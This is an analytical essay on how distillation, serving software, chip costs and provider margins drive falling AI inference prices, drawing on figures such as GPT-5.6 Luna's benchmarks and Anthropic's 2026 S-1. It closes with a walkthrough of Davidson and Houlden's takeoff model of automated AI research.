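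Overtraining makes a model less efficient to train but more efficient to run, so it can make runtime efficiency improve faster than training efficiency. But a 5x saving equals only about a year and a half of progress at 3x a year, and a developer can't make the same saving again without better data or methods.

### How distillation works

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer collects a large set of prompts, has the teacher answer them, and trains the student to predict those answers token by token, as in pretraining. A developer who controls the teacher can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. These contain more information than the single token the teacher produced, because they show which other tokens were nearly as likely.

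To teach reasoning, the developer has the teacher model write out its working before each answer. Where the developer can check the answers, as in mathematics, it discards attempts with wrong answers. The student then learns to reproduce the remaining texts, including the working, and tends to use the same methods on new problems.

Epoch AI gives DistilBERT, from 2019, as an early example of a small model trained by a large one. It kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 40% fewer parameters, so it needs about 1.7x less compute per token. Microsoft's Phi models are trained largely on text generated by larger models. Phi 4, which has 14 billion parameters, had the lowest price in Epoch AI's 900x trend.

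In January 2025, DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples of R1's output, including reasoning traces. On the 2024 AIME, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same base model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning and no teacher.

Running the student models saves less compute than their sizes suggest. R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so the 32-billion-parameter student needs almost as many FLOP per token, though far less memory. The 7-billion-parameter student needs about a fifth of R1's FLOP per token, but it scored 55.5%.

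### GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.5

A more recent pair of models shows how close a cheap model can come to a flagship. In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of three new models, eleven weeks after its previous flagship, GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) doesn't give Luna's size or training method, so the comparison is evidence about cheap models in general and only possibly about distillation.

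Luna launched at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, a fifth of GPT-5.5's prices. Three weeks later, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, to a twenty-fifth of GPT-5.5's (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). The price ratio therefore can't be a reliable measure of how much less computation Luna needs than GPT-5.5.

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compares the two models on 23 benchmarks from OpenAI's launch tables. Luna won 9 and lost 14, but it won 7 of the 10 that test agents or professional work. The table shows some of the results.

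| Benchmark | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam (long professional tasks) | 50.3% | 46.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 62.7% | 59.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 92.3% | 93.6% |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 58.5% | 72.5% |
| MRCR, 256,000 to 512,000 tokens (recall from long texts) | 41.3% | 81.5% |
| KernelGen (writing fast code for AI chips) | 22.4% | 29.3% |
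| PostTrainBench Lite (improving another model) | 29.6% | 38.8% |

The last two rows are from OpenAI's tests of AI research skills. The two models score almost the same on OpenAI's combined index, at 41.9% and 41.7%, although Luna trails on three of the four individual tests OpenAI lists.

### Byrnes's explanation of the runtime trend

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that as the largest models improve, so do the small models that learn from them, which lets the small models reach scores that used to require larger models. He also counts distillation from long reasoning to shorter reasoning, which reduces tokens per task.

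A reader objected that distillation should bring only a one-time gain. Small models improved a lot when developers first used distillation, but the gap between Google's Gemini Pro models and its smaller Flash models has presumably stayed about the same since then. Byrnes replied with a hypothetical example in which one developer distils an older Claude Opus into a model with 100 billion parameters. Another developer might match that model's scores by distilling a newer Opus into 40 billion parameters, which would cut the compute per token 2.5x. The reader accepted this for distilled models of a fixed size. Costs can fall while the gap between large and small models stays constant, provided the large models keep improving.

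However, a larger model is not always a better teacher. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2025) found, in experiments with students of under 3 billion parameters, that the best teacher size grows in proportion to student size. If this holds for larger models, a student of fixed size benefits from a better-trained teacher but not from one that is merely much bigger.

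Serving software and quantization look weaker than the other possible causes, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the price per parameter fell relatively little. But overtraining, better training text and better architectures also let developers use smaller models, as DeepSeek did with V4-Flash.

The R1 experiment is the best direct evidence for distillation because it compared models with and without a teacher that were the same size and so cost the same per token. A single round of distillation produced a large gain in mathematics. Attributing most of a multi-year trend to distillation would require similar comparisons for the models that set the lowest prices, but their developers rarely publish enough information for this.

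### Capability per parameter

Research on how much capability each parameter provides offers another test. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's density as

**density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score / actual parameters**

A 3-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 9-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. The reference sizes are estimated from a scaling law fitted to how well six small models, ranging from 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, predicted correct answers to benchmark questions. Larger, well-trained models provided the data for converting prediction error into benchmark scores. The reference size assumes training on 1 trillion tokens.

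Among 29 open models, the highest density so far doubled about every 3.3 months. Meta's first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. A later version of the study, covering 51 models up to April 2025, found a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, reaching the same score takes about 11x fewer parameters each year.

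This is much faster than the 3x software estimate, partly because the trend includes only models that set a new record, starting from a weak one. It also counts overtraining as a gain in density, since the reference models get 1 trillion tokens regardless of how many the real model used. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better data. They also warn that some developers include material resembling benchmark questions in pretraining, which inflates the scores.

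They also compared density with prices. The price of beating GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024, or about 28x a year. Their original estimate of density growth was about 12x a year, which leaves a factor of 2.3x a year for serving software, chips and margins together. By this comparison, smaller models were the main cause of the fall in prices, as Byrnes's explanation requires, whether or not they were trained by larger ones.

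Xiao and colleagues also found evidence that seems to contradict Byrnes. They compared five models that developers had made by pruning or distilling larger ones, and only Gemma 2 9B had a higher density, or capability per parameter, than the original. The other four, including two small Llama 3.2 models, had a lower density. Xiao and colleagues suspect the developers had not trained these four for long enough.

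This result counts against Byrnes's argument less than it appears to, because the price trend compares a new small model with an old large one. A student can have a lower density than its teacher and still need far fewer parameters than a model from two years earlier. The five models also predate the wide use of reasoning traces. But the result shows that distillation doesn't automatically preserve capability per parameter, and that a student's quality depends on further training as well as on its teacher.

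### The teacher's training compute

Studies of training efficiency usually count only the compute used to train the model being studied. By that measure, DistilBERT was a 33-fold gain in efficiency, because training it took 3% of the compute that Google used to train BERT. But DistilBERT learned from BERT, so a developer starting from nothing would have to train both models, using 103% of BERT's training compute. If ten such models shared BERT as their teacher, the average would be 13% per model.

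Generating the examples adds very little compute. If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens (an invented figure), R1 used about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to write them, less than 0.01% of the compute for pretraining V3. Nearly all of the omitted compute was used to train the teacher.

So distillation exaggerates training efficiency much more than runtime efficiency. A student costs less to run, whatever its teacher cost to train, so DistilBERT's 1.7x runtime saving needs no correction. But the saving is harder to attribute to progress in software. If students improve because developers train their teachers with more compute each year, part of the 3x gain comes from that extra compute, even though it looks like better software in inference prices.

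But distillation can't be the only source of the measured gains in training efficiency. Epoch AI notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

A student that only imitates its teacher makes an existing capability cheaper but doesn't extend what the best models can do. Someone has to train a better teacher before the next capability can become cheap this way, which matters if AI systems are to speed up research without more chips. Cheap students can help indirectly by freeing compute or generating practice data, but the improvement in the best model then comes from additional training.

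### Facts, long texts and brittleness

Benchmark scores can hide how much factual knowledge a small model has lost. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested models on 1,400 questions about facts ranging from well known to obscure, such as the year a museum opened. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it has to store a fact like this in its parameters, each of which can hold about 2 to 4 bits according to earlier research.

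Li estimated how scores changed over time among open models of the same size, from September 2023 to June 2026. Factual recall rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas the densing law would have predicted 1.29 points. In a similar analysis of GPQA Diamond, scores rose by about 2 points a month at constant size. Newer small models are therefore much better at answering difficult science questions, with no noticeable gain in factual recall.

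GPT-4o mini answered 55.4% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 62.2% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Li could not separate this gap from the effect of a probable difference in model size. Some newer models also score lower because they decline to answer when unsure, and the test counts a refusal as a wrong answer.

The cost of a fixed capability therefore falls more slowly if the capability includes broad factual knowledge. Li found that factual recall depends more on a model's total parameters than on the number it uses for each token, so developers can partly avoid the problem with a mixture of experts. Such a model can store many facts without using more FLOP per token, although the provider still has to pay for the memory. A search tool can also supply missing facts, but this uses extra tokens.

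The evidence that distilled models are brittle more generally is weaker. Epoch AI believes they are, but gave no measurements to support this. A good test would compare models of the same size, trained with and without a teacher, on tasks unlike the benchmarks their developers had in mind.

Luna's results at least show how uneven a cheap model's abilities can be. It scores about half as high as GPT-5.5 on recall from long texts, but only 1.3 points lower on GPQA Diamond. GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model in Luna's family, scored 89.6% on the same long-text test, so the weakness is specific to Luna. A price index based on GPQA Diamond would treat Luna as nearly equal to GPT-5.5, but a company that needs to find details in long documents could not replace GPT-5.5 with Luna.

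## Price cuts and profit margins at the model providers

About a year before it cut Luna's price by 80%, OpenAI cut the price of o3, its main reasoning model at the time, by the same percentage. On 10 June 2025 the price fell from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. As Willison (2025) pointed out, o3 then cost the same as GPT-4.1 and slightly less than GPT-4o, neither of which is a reasoning model.

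OpenAI kept the same model, so measuring this price fall doesn't require a benchmark to hold quality fixed. LatestLY's *OpenAI o3 Model Price Reduced by 80% as Company Launches o3-pro* (2025) quotes the company's announcement: "We optimized our inference stack that serves o3. Same exact model—just cheaper." The inference stack is the software that schedules requests and runs the model on the chips. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, added that the company had not changed or quantized the weights.

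An unchanged model needs the same FLOP per token, and users have no reason to expect longer or shorter answers. The 5x fall in o3's price must have come from better use of the chips, cheaper chips, a lower markup or some mix of these. Chip prices can't have changed much in the two months after o3's launch, although OpenAI could have moved the model to newer chips. Most of the cut therefore came from serving software, the markup or both, and OpenAI's announcement gave no figure for either.

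OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cut the price of o3, whether or not its own costs had fallen. According to Neowin's *OpenAI slashes o3 price by 80%* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro offered nearly the same performance at a quarter of the cost. With Epoch AI's weighting of three input tokens to one output token, o3 went from $17.50 to $3.50 per million tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $3.44 on prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. The close match suggests that OpenAI based its new price on Google's. Better software may still have made that price affordable for OpenAI, but a 5x improvement from software alone would be exceptional. DeepSeek measured an improvement of less than 2x for V4 from overlapping computation with communication.

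### From price to cost

Gross margin is the share of the price left after the cost of providing the service. If a provider's margin changes, its costs and prices fall at different rates:

**fall in cost = fall in price × (1 − old margin) / (1 − new margin)**

Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens at a gross margin of 40%, so its cost is $6. If it halves the price to $5 and its margin rises to 60%, its cost is now $2. The cost has fallen 3x and the price only 2x, so the price cut understates the gain in efficiency. If the margin instead fell from 60% to 40%, the cost would drop from $4 to $3, or about 1.3x, and the same price cut would overstate the gain.

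The same formula gives the fall in cost behind a 5x price cut like o3's. The margins here are invented except for 85%, which DeepSeek calculated for its own servers at R1's list price.

| Margin before | Margin after | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 7.5x |
| 50% | 50% | 5x |
| 80% | 50% | 2x |
| 85% | 25% | None |

If o3 was as profitable at launch as R1 was at list price, OpenAI could have made the whole price cut without any technical progress and still covered its computing costs. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026) argues more generally that a lower price reflects either better economics or a subsidy, and that a price list doesn't show which.

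Shrinking margins can lower prices only by a limited amount, however. Cutting a margin from 85% to zero would lower prices 6.7x, and it could happen only once. The price of GPT-4-level performance on GPQA Diamond fell 312x in 21 months, so a margin cut of that size would explain about a third of the fall on a logarithmic scale. Margin cuts can explain a larger share of slower price declines. If prices fell 5x in a year, a drop in margin from 80% to 50% would account for more than half of the decline on the same scale.

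### Gross margins at OpenAI and Anthropic

Few margin figures are public, and they don't all count the same things. The newsletter analysis *OpenAI vs Anthropic* (aiafterhours) gives gross margins after inference costs of 40% for Anthropic and 33% for OpenAI, apparently for 2025. By mid-2026, technology analyst Evans (2026) considered it clear that inference had positive gross margins, though he thought the industry was far from settling its pricing.

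Better data on Anthropic became available in October 2026, when the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company must publish before selling shares to the public. An amendment a week later added third-quarter data. The table combines revenue and compute spending from *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, with ratios from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). The compute figure for the first quarter of 2026 is the nine-month total minus the second and third quarters.

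| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | $0.58 |
| October to December 2025 | $2.0 billion | About $3.0 billion | $0.67 to $0.69 |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

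These ratios are not gross margins, because the compute includes training new models, as Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, notes. But they do set a minimum. Serving customers can't have used more than all of the compute, so Anthropic kept at least 52% of its revenue after the computing cost of inference in the second quarter of 2026, and at least 42% in the third. (Other costs of sales, such as payments to partners, would lower the gross margin.)

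The actual margin can be roughly estimated from the 2025 numbers. At a 40% margin, inference cost Anthropic about $2.8 billion that year, and aiafterhours puts training at $4.1 billion. The total is close to the $7.4 billion of compute in the table, and inference is about 40% of it. If inference took the same share in the second quarter of 2026, it cost $2.2 billion and the margin was about 81%. Its share was probably larger, since revenue more than doubled in that quarter, which would put the margin between 52% and 81%.

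Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* has an even higher figure in its title. If that margin applied to all second-quarter revenue, serving customers would have cost $1.7 billion, or 31% of compute spending. That is possible if Anthropic was spending heavily on research, but a figure this high may also leave out some serving costs.

Serving free users is one such cost. Suppose a company spends 30 cents per dollar of revenue on serving paying customers and 20 cents on serving free users. Its gross margin is 50% if it counts both as costs of sales, and 70% if it counts the spending on free users as marketing. The Information reported that some AI startups classify part of their inference spending as marketing. The choice matters most for OpenAI, because ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users and a free version. The 70% margin is more relevant to a study of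 token prices, because it compares what customers pay for tokens with the cost of producing them.

Sales through partners cause a similar problem. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Strauss and O'Reilly's *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026), but the company does not disclose how much it pays each of them. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) adds that Anthropic reports revenue gross, before subtracting partners' shares, while some competitors report it net. If a customer pays $100 through a partner that keeps $20, for tokens that cost $40 to produce, the margin is 40% when the $20 is counted as a cost of sales, 50% when the company records only $80 of revenue, and 60% when the $20 is counted as a marketing expense. Accounting treatment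 alone can therefore produce either of the margins in the earlier worked example.

Anthropic's margin on inference probably rose between 2025 and mid-2026, since even the minimum for the second quarter of 2026 is above the 2025 margin of 40%. If so, its costs fell more than its prices. By the formula, the factor by which costs fell was 1.25 times the factor for prices if the margin reached 52%, and about 3 times if it reached 81%.

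Better software may explain only part of that difference. Anthropic contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Strauss and O'Reilly compare it to an airline that has to pay for its planes whether or not the seats are full. In the second quarter, revenue rose 144% and compute costs only 64%, which could mean that customers filled capacity Anthropic had already paid for. A provider can gain this way only until its idle chips are in use. Subscriptions, which brought in 21% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, complicate the margin further, because a subscriber who uses more tokens within the plan's limits raises costs without paying more.

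The S-1 doesn't resolve these questions because it gives neither the number of tokens Anthropic processed nor its cost per token. Strauss and O'Reilly want US regulators to require both, as they already require oil producers to report their output and average cost per barrel.

### Price tiers and the May 2024 break

Margins may also explain why cheap and expensive models followed different price paths. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* divides models by their price per million input tokens and fits a separate trend to each group:

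| Tier | Input price | Halving time | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 1.9x |
| Middle | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 1.6x |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 3.59 years | 1.2x |

The fit for flagship prices is so poor that the paper treats them as having no steady decline. Even the faster rates are far below the 5x to 10x that other studies find at fixed capability, partly because a model that becomes cheap enough changes tier. The paper's example for the middle tier is a 15x fall, or 3.7x a year, from GPT-4 at $30 in March 2023 to GPT-4.1 at $2 in April 2025. However, GPT-4 was a flagship by the paper's definition.

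The paper attributes the high price of flagship models largely to a premium for reasoning. From late 2024 to mid-2025, reasoning models cost between 0.5 and 83 times as much as other models, and 31.5 times as much on average. The paper infers that this premium reflected market power, because DeepSeek launched R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens when o1 cost $15, and no company could have charged so little if reasoning were inherently expensive to provide. DeepSeek's server data support the claim that R1 was profitable at its list price. But o1 may have been a much larger model, so the comparison can't show how much of the $15 was profit. OpenAI cut o3's price five months after R1's launch, which is consistent with high margins on early reasoning models, though better serving software would also explain it.

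The paper dates the start of a price war using a Chow test, which checks whether two separate trend lines fit the data much better than one. Of all possible dates, May 2024 gives the highest test statistic, 5.74. In that month OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-4, and DeepSeek entered the market with V2 at $0.14. July 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini, fits almost as well, with a statistic of 5.29.

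The reported p-value of 0.005 is too low because it assumes the break date was fixed in advance. A search over many dates will produce a high test statistic somewhere by chance. In standard tables for such a search, the 5% threshold is about 5.86 for a trend with two parameters, and the statistic for this break is just below it. The sample is also small, with 16 prices before the break and 44 after.

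Competition clearly increased. By the paper's figures, OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% in three years, and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% in 18 months. Yet the paper's productivity index improved 4.1x during 2024 and only 1.04x during 2025, and the paper attributes the 2024 jump to technology. The index measures quality per dollar of price, so it rises when a provider accepts a thinner margin, just as it does when a model improves. Neither the index nor the break date can therefore separate the effects of technology from those of competition.

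### Prices and costs in 2026

Anthropic's list prices continued to fall, with larger drops for its Opus models than for its cheaper Sonnet models. The 2025 prices are from Willison and the 2026 prices are from Sacra, with the input price listed first.

| Anthropic model line | June 2025 | Late 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | $15 / $75 (Opus 4) | $4 / $20 (Opus 5.5) | 3.75x |
| Sonnet | $3 / $15 (Sonnet 4) | $2 / $10 (Sonnet 5.5) | 1.5x |

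Anthropic also introduced a more expensive line. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so the price per token fell by a factor of only 1.5 for customers who moved from Opus 4 to Fable for their hardest work.

The effect on customers' bills was smaller still. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that contract discounts and price reductions on new model versions lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about 3% of what third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been, or a price decline of roughly 1.15x a year, compared with Roodman's estimate of 13x for a fixed capability. Anthropic's customers were mostly getting better models for a similar price, which counts as a price decline in a study at fixed capability but not in a company's revenue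 figures.

OpenAI cut its prices more aggressively. *Anthropic's Invasion of Slack, OpenAI Cuts Inference Costs in Half* (The Information, June 2026) reported that OpenAI's inference costs had halved. At a starting margin of 33%, that saving would have raised the margin to about 67% if prices had stayed the same. OpenAI instead cut Luna's price 5x that summer, which is more than halved costs can explain. Unless Luna became cheaper to serve for other reasons too, OpenAI accepted a lower margin on it. By mid-August, Luna ranked third by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models.

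Meanwhile, chips became more expensive for buyers who needed them quickly. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its total compute spending. The company said in its filing that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and charitable donations, fell from 19% to 15%, mainly because of the cost of short-term compute.

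Anthropic's prices fell slightly while part of its computing became more expensive. Scarce chips raise the cost of a token without making the software less efficient, so a study that assumes chips get steadily cheaper would underestimate software progress in such a period. The thinner margin pushes an estimate based on prices the other way, toward overestimating progress, because prices fall relative to costs.

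Scarce chips may also explain why DeepSeek raised the prices of its V4 models. It charges twice as much for V4-Pro at peak times. A token takes the same computation at any hour, so the higher peak price suggests that DeepSeek was short of capacity. An index of record-low prices would not show these increases.

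## How a takeoff model treats runtime efficiency

Whether AI progress would speed up by itself depends more on how many automated researchers a company could run on its chips than on the price of a token. Takeoff models simulate the feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software. Davidson and Houlden's model, which Forethought published in August 2025, holds the number of chips fixed and starts when AI can do all the work of human AI researchers.

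### The law of motion

The model has three equations. (The full version also has constants that convert units, which don't affect the argument.)

**dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)**

**R = L^α × C^(1−α)**

**L = constant × S**

S is the level of software, dS/dt is how fast it improves, and a is a constant. R is research input, which combines cognitive labour (L) with compute for experiments (C). The exponent α is labour's share of research input. λ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's efforts, and β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. The first equation is the one Erdil and colleagues fitted to Stockfish, except that research input here has two parts. The third equation creates the feedback loop, because the AI systems now do the research and better software means more of them.

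Dividing the first equation by S gives a growth rate of a × R^λ × S^(−β). Since C is fixed and L grows in proportion to S, R grows as S^α, so

**growth rate of S = constant × S^(λα − β)**

Doubling S therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα − β) and the time to the next doubling by 2^(β − λα). Davidson and Houlden write p for λα and r for λα/β. Then β equals p/r, and

**next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))**

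If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is 1, the exponent is zero and the pace stays constant. If r is below 1, progress slows. The value of p affects only how quickly the pace changes.

The median values correspond to an α of 0.5, a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.25, which give a p of 0.3 and an r of 1.2. With these numbers, doubling the AI workforce speeds up research by a factor of 2^0.3, or 1.23. The next improvements are also harder to find, which slows research by a factor of 2^0.25, or 1.19. On net, research goes about 3.5% faster.

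The second equation assumes that labour can always make up for a shortage of compute, though with diminishing returns. If some experiments are indispensable, more AI researchers would eventually add almost nothing, whatever the initial value of r.

### Four doublings by hand

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. They define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They guess that this would make software progress 8 times as fast at first, with a range of 2 to 32. At 8 times the speed, the first doubling would take 11.4 days. The table continues from there with no limit on how good software can get. It also includes 0.83, the estimate from chess, for comparison.

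| | r = 0.83 | r = 1.2 | r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 11.4 days | 11.4 days | 11.4 days |
| Second | 11.9 days | 11.0 days | 10.1 days |
| Third | 12.4 days | 10.6 days | 8.9 days |
| Fourth | 13.0 days | 10.3 days | 7.8 days |
| Time to 16x better software | 49 days | 43 days | 38 days |

Over the first four doublings, r hardly matters. Starting with a speed-up of 2 instead of 8 would make every time in the table four times as long, a far bigger change than moving r across the threshold.

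The differences grow later. With r at 2.5, the pace of progress doubles after 5.6 doublings of software. With r at 1.2, it takes 20 doublings, a millionfold improvement. If the doublings never stopped, software would reach an infinite level after 97 days in the first case and 335 in the second, which is impossible. To avoid this, Davidson and Houlden lower r by a fixed amount with each doubling, so that it reaches zero when software hits its limit. They guess that the limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. An r that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 after a sixth of that distance. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, the midpoint of their range, progress accelerates for a little under two orders of magnitude and then slows.

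The model was run many times, with each input drawn from its range. In about 60% of runs, AI made at least as much progress within one year as it would in three years at recent rates, and in about 20%, at least as much as it would in ten.

The small value of p also explains why the pace of progress changes less in this model than in Eth and Davidson's examples. They leave out the losses from working in parallel, which in effect sets p to 1. When r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last in their version, but 9% longer with a p of 0.3.

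### Counting software in copies

Software can improve in several ways, but the model represents them all with one variable, S, so they need a common unit. Davidson and Houlden use the number of parallel copies. If new software lets a company run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, S has doubled. Any other improvement counts as a doubling if it speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would.

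A company can use a gain in runtime efficiency to run more copies of an AI researcher or, where the hardware allows, to make each copy think faster. In the takeoff model, faster thinking speeds up progress more than extra copies do, because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate a colleague's work. In one estimate of the initial speed-up, 30 times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast, while researchers who think 30 times as fast make progress 5.5 times as fast.

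Gains in training efficiency are harder to convert into extra copies than gains in runtime efficiency. A company that doubles its training efficiency can train a more capable model with the same compute, and someone has to judge how many copies of the old model would be equally useful. Davidson and Houlden cite small machine-learning experiments that suggest each doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. They settle on 2, so they treat a 2x gain in training efficiency as equivalent to having four times as many copies.

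The company could instead use the same 2x gain to train a smaller model that is as capable as the old one. Under the conversion rule for training and runtime gains, it could then run 1.4 to 2 times as many copies. If the judgement about capability is right, making models smarter is a much better use of a training gain than making them cheaper, and runtime efficiency contributes less to the feedback loop than training efficiency does. But the judgement is hard to test. For some research problems, no number of weaker models could replace one that is able to solve them.

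Davidson reached the same figure with slightly different reasoning in an online exchange with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He thought that doubling training compute produces one or two doublings of a model's output per unit of runtime compute, and that better algorithms also improve runtime efficiency, for about two doublings in total. Adding the two effects isn't necessarily double counting, because doubling physical compute also makes the best model about 1.4 times larger and more expensive to run, while an equivalent improvement in algorithms doesn't. That difference amounts to half a doubling.

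### From 1.4 to 1.2

The starting point for r is the estimate of 1.4 for training image classifiers, which Davidson and Houlden consider the best data available. They then make five adjustments:

| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Better training produces more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
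| Researchers can't move on to larger hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before full automation arrives | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The second adjustment covers fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding (software around a model that lets it use tools or work in steps). These methods can make a model's reasoning faster as well as better, but Davidson and Houlden note that returns might diminish strongly if the underlying model stays the same.

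The third adjustment, for holding compute fixed, is smaller than their own model would suggest. With an α of 0.5, compute contributes as much to research as labour does. If compute had been growing as fast as the number of researchers, holding it fixed should halve r, from 4 to 2, and the remaining adjustments would bring it to about 0.8. They give two reasons for a smaller cut. The most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, so growth in compute has not let researchers do many more of them, and post-training needs less compute. The first reason is debatable, since developers also learn a lot from small experiments.

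The fourth adjustment accounts for algorithms that work only at a scale that wasn't previously available. Researchers may have found easy improvements each time they got larger computers, and on fixed hardware those improvements would run out. Davidson and Houlden estimate the effect from the two doubling times for image classifiers, 9 and 16 months, because the 16-month figure holds the level of capability fixed. The cut could be larger for language models, because Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the measured gain in training efficiency to changes whose value grows with scale.

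For the last step, they assume that software is about 10 orders of magnitude from its limit and that r falls by 0.17 with each order of magnitude of progress. At about half an order of magnitude a year, progress up to 2030 would lower r by 0.5.

The two increases multiply r by 2.9 and the three cuts multiply it by 0.3, so r ends up close to its starting value. Small changes to any step can move r across the threshold of 1. Using 1.7 for the value of capability, as the machine-learning experiments suggest, gives a final r of 1.02, while using 2.5 gives 1.5. Davidson and Houlden therefore give r a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, with about 60% of the distribution above 1.

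### Runtime efficiency on its own

Because the conversion from capability to copies is so speculative, Davidson and Houlden also estimate r for runtime efficiency alone. To convert training gains into runtime gains, they lower the 1.4 to about 1, although any value from 0.7 to 1.4 would be consistent with the conversion rule.

They then raise their estimate of r to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques that cut running costs without improving pretraining. Their examples are distillation, pruning, quantization, sending easier tasks to smaller models, and caching. They expect caching to help most with agents that reread the same text many times. They conclude that r is fairly likely to be above 1 even if AI never becomes more capable.

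The increase is Davidson and Houlden's judgement. They did not fit it to measured declines in the price of inference or estimate how much research effort went into each technique. Estimating the increase from data would require both, because r compares the growth of efficiency with the growth of effort. A technique that halves running costs raises r only if it took less work than usual to find.

The efficiency-only estimate of 1–2 also leaves out the three cuts that lowered the main estimate from 4 to 1.2. Applying them in full would lower it to 0.3–0.6, well below the threshold. That would probably be too large a reduction, since engineers can test a new quantization scheme on an existing model with little compute, and caching doesn't depend on ever larger training runs. The cut for worsening returns is harder to avoid because utilisation and numerical precision can only be improved so far.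 Applying only that cut gives about 0.7–1.4. Acceleration from runtime efficiency gains alone therefore remains possible, but the case for it is weaker than the 1–2 range suggests.

Some other fields Eth and Davidson list give more direct evidence about runtime, because the programs need little or no training and the estimates don't have to be converted from training gains. Their central estimates of r are 0.8 for chess, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best solution under a set of linear constraints) and 3.5 for solvers that look for a way to make a logical formula true. These estimates vary widely, and Eth and Davidson give all three less weight than image recognition because these programs are less like the systems that would automate research.

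### Separate requirements for training and running

An earlier model by Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, has separate compute requirements for training AI and running it. His best guess was that AI able to do nearly all cognitive work would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms, and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes the model's three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research, each of which uses capital, labour and effective compute.

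Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes between performing a task and automating it. Suppose an AI can perform half of all cognitive tasks, but the world has only enough compute to run one copy. The AI has not automated those tasks, because one copy can't replace all the people who do them. Training compute determines which tasks AI can perform, and runtime compute determines how many workers it can replace.

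Runtime compute was rarely the constraint in Davidson's simulations. Training an AI takes so much more compute than running it that the chips used for training could afterwards run an enormous number of copies. If a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP took 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, the same chips could then run 10¹³ copies, which agrees with Davidson's figure of about 10 trillion. With so many copies available, a further improvement in runtime efficiency would add little to what AI could automate.

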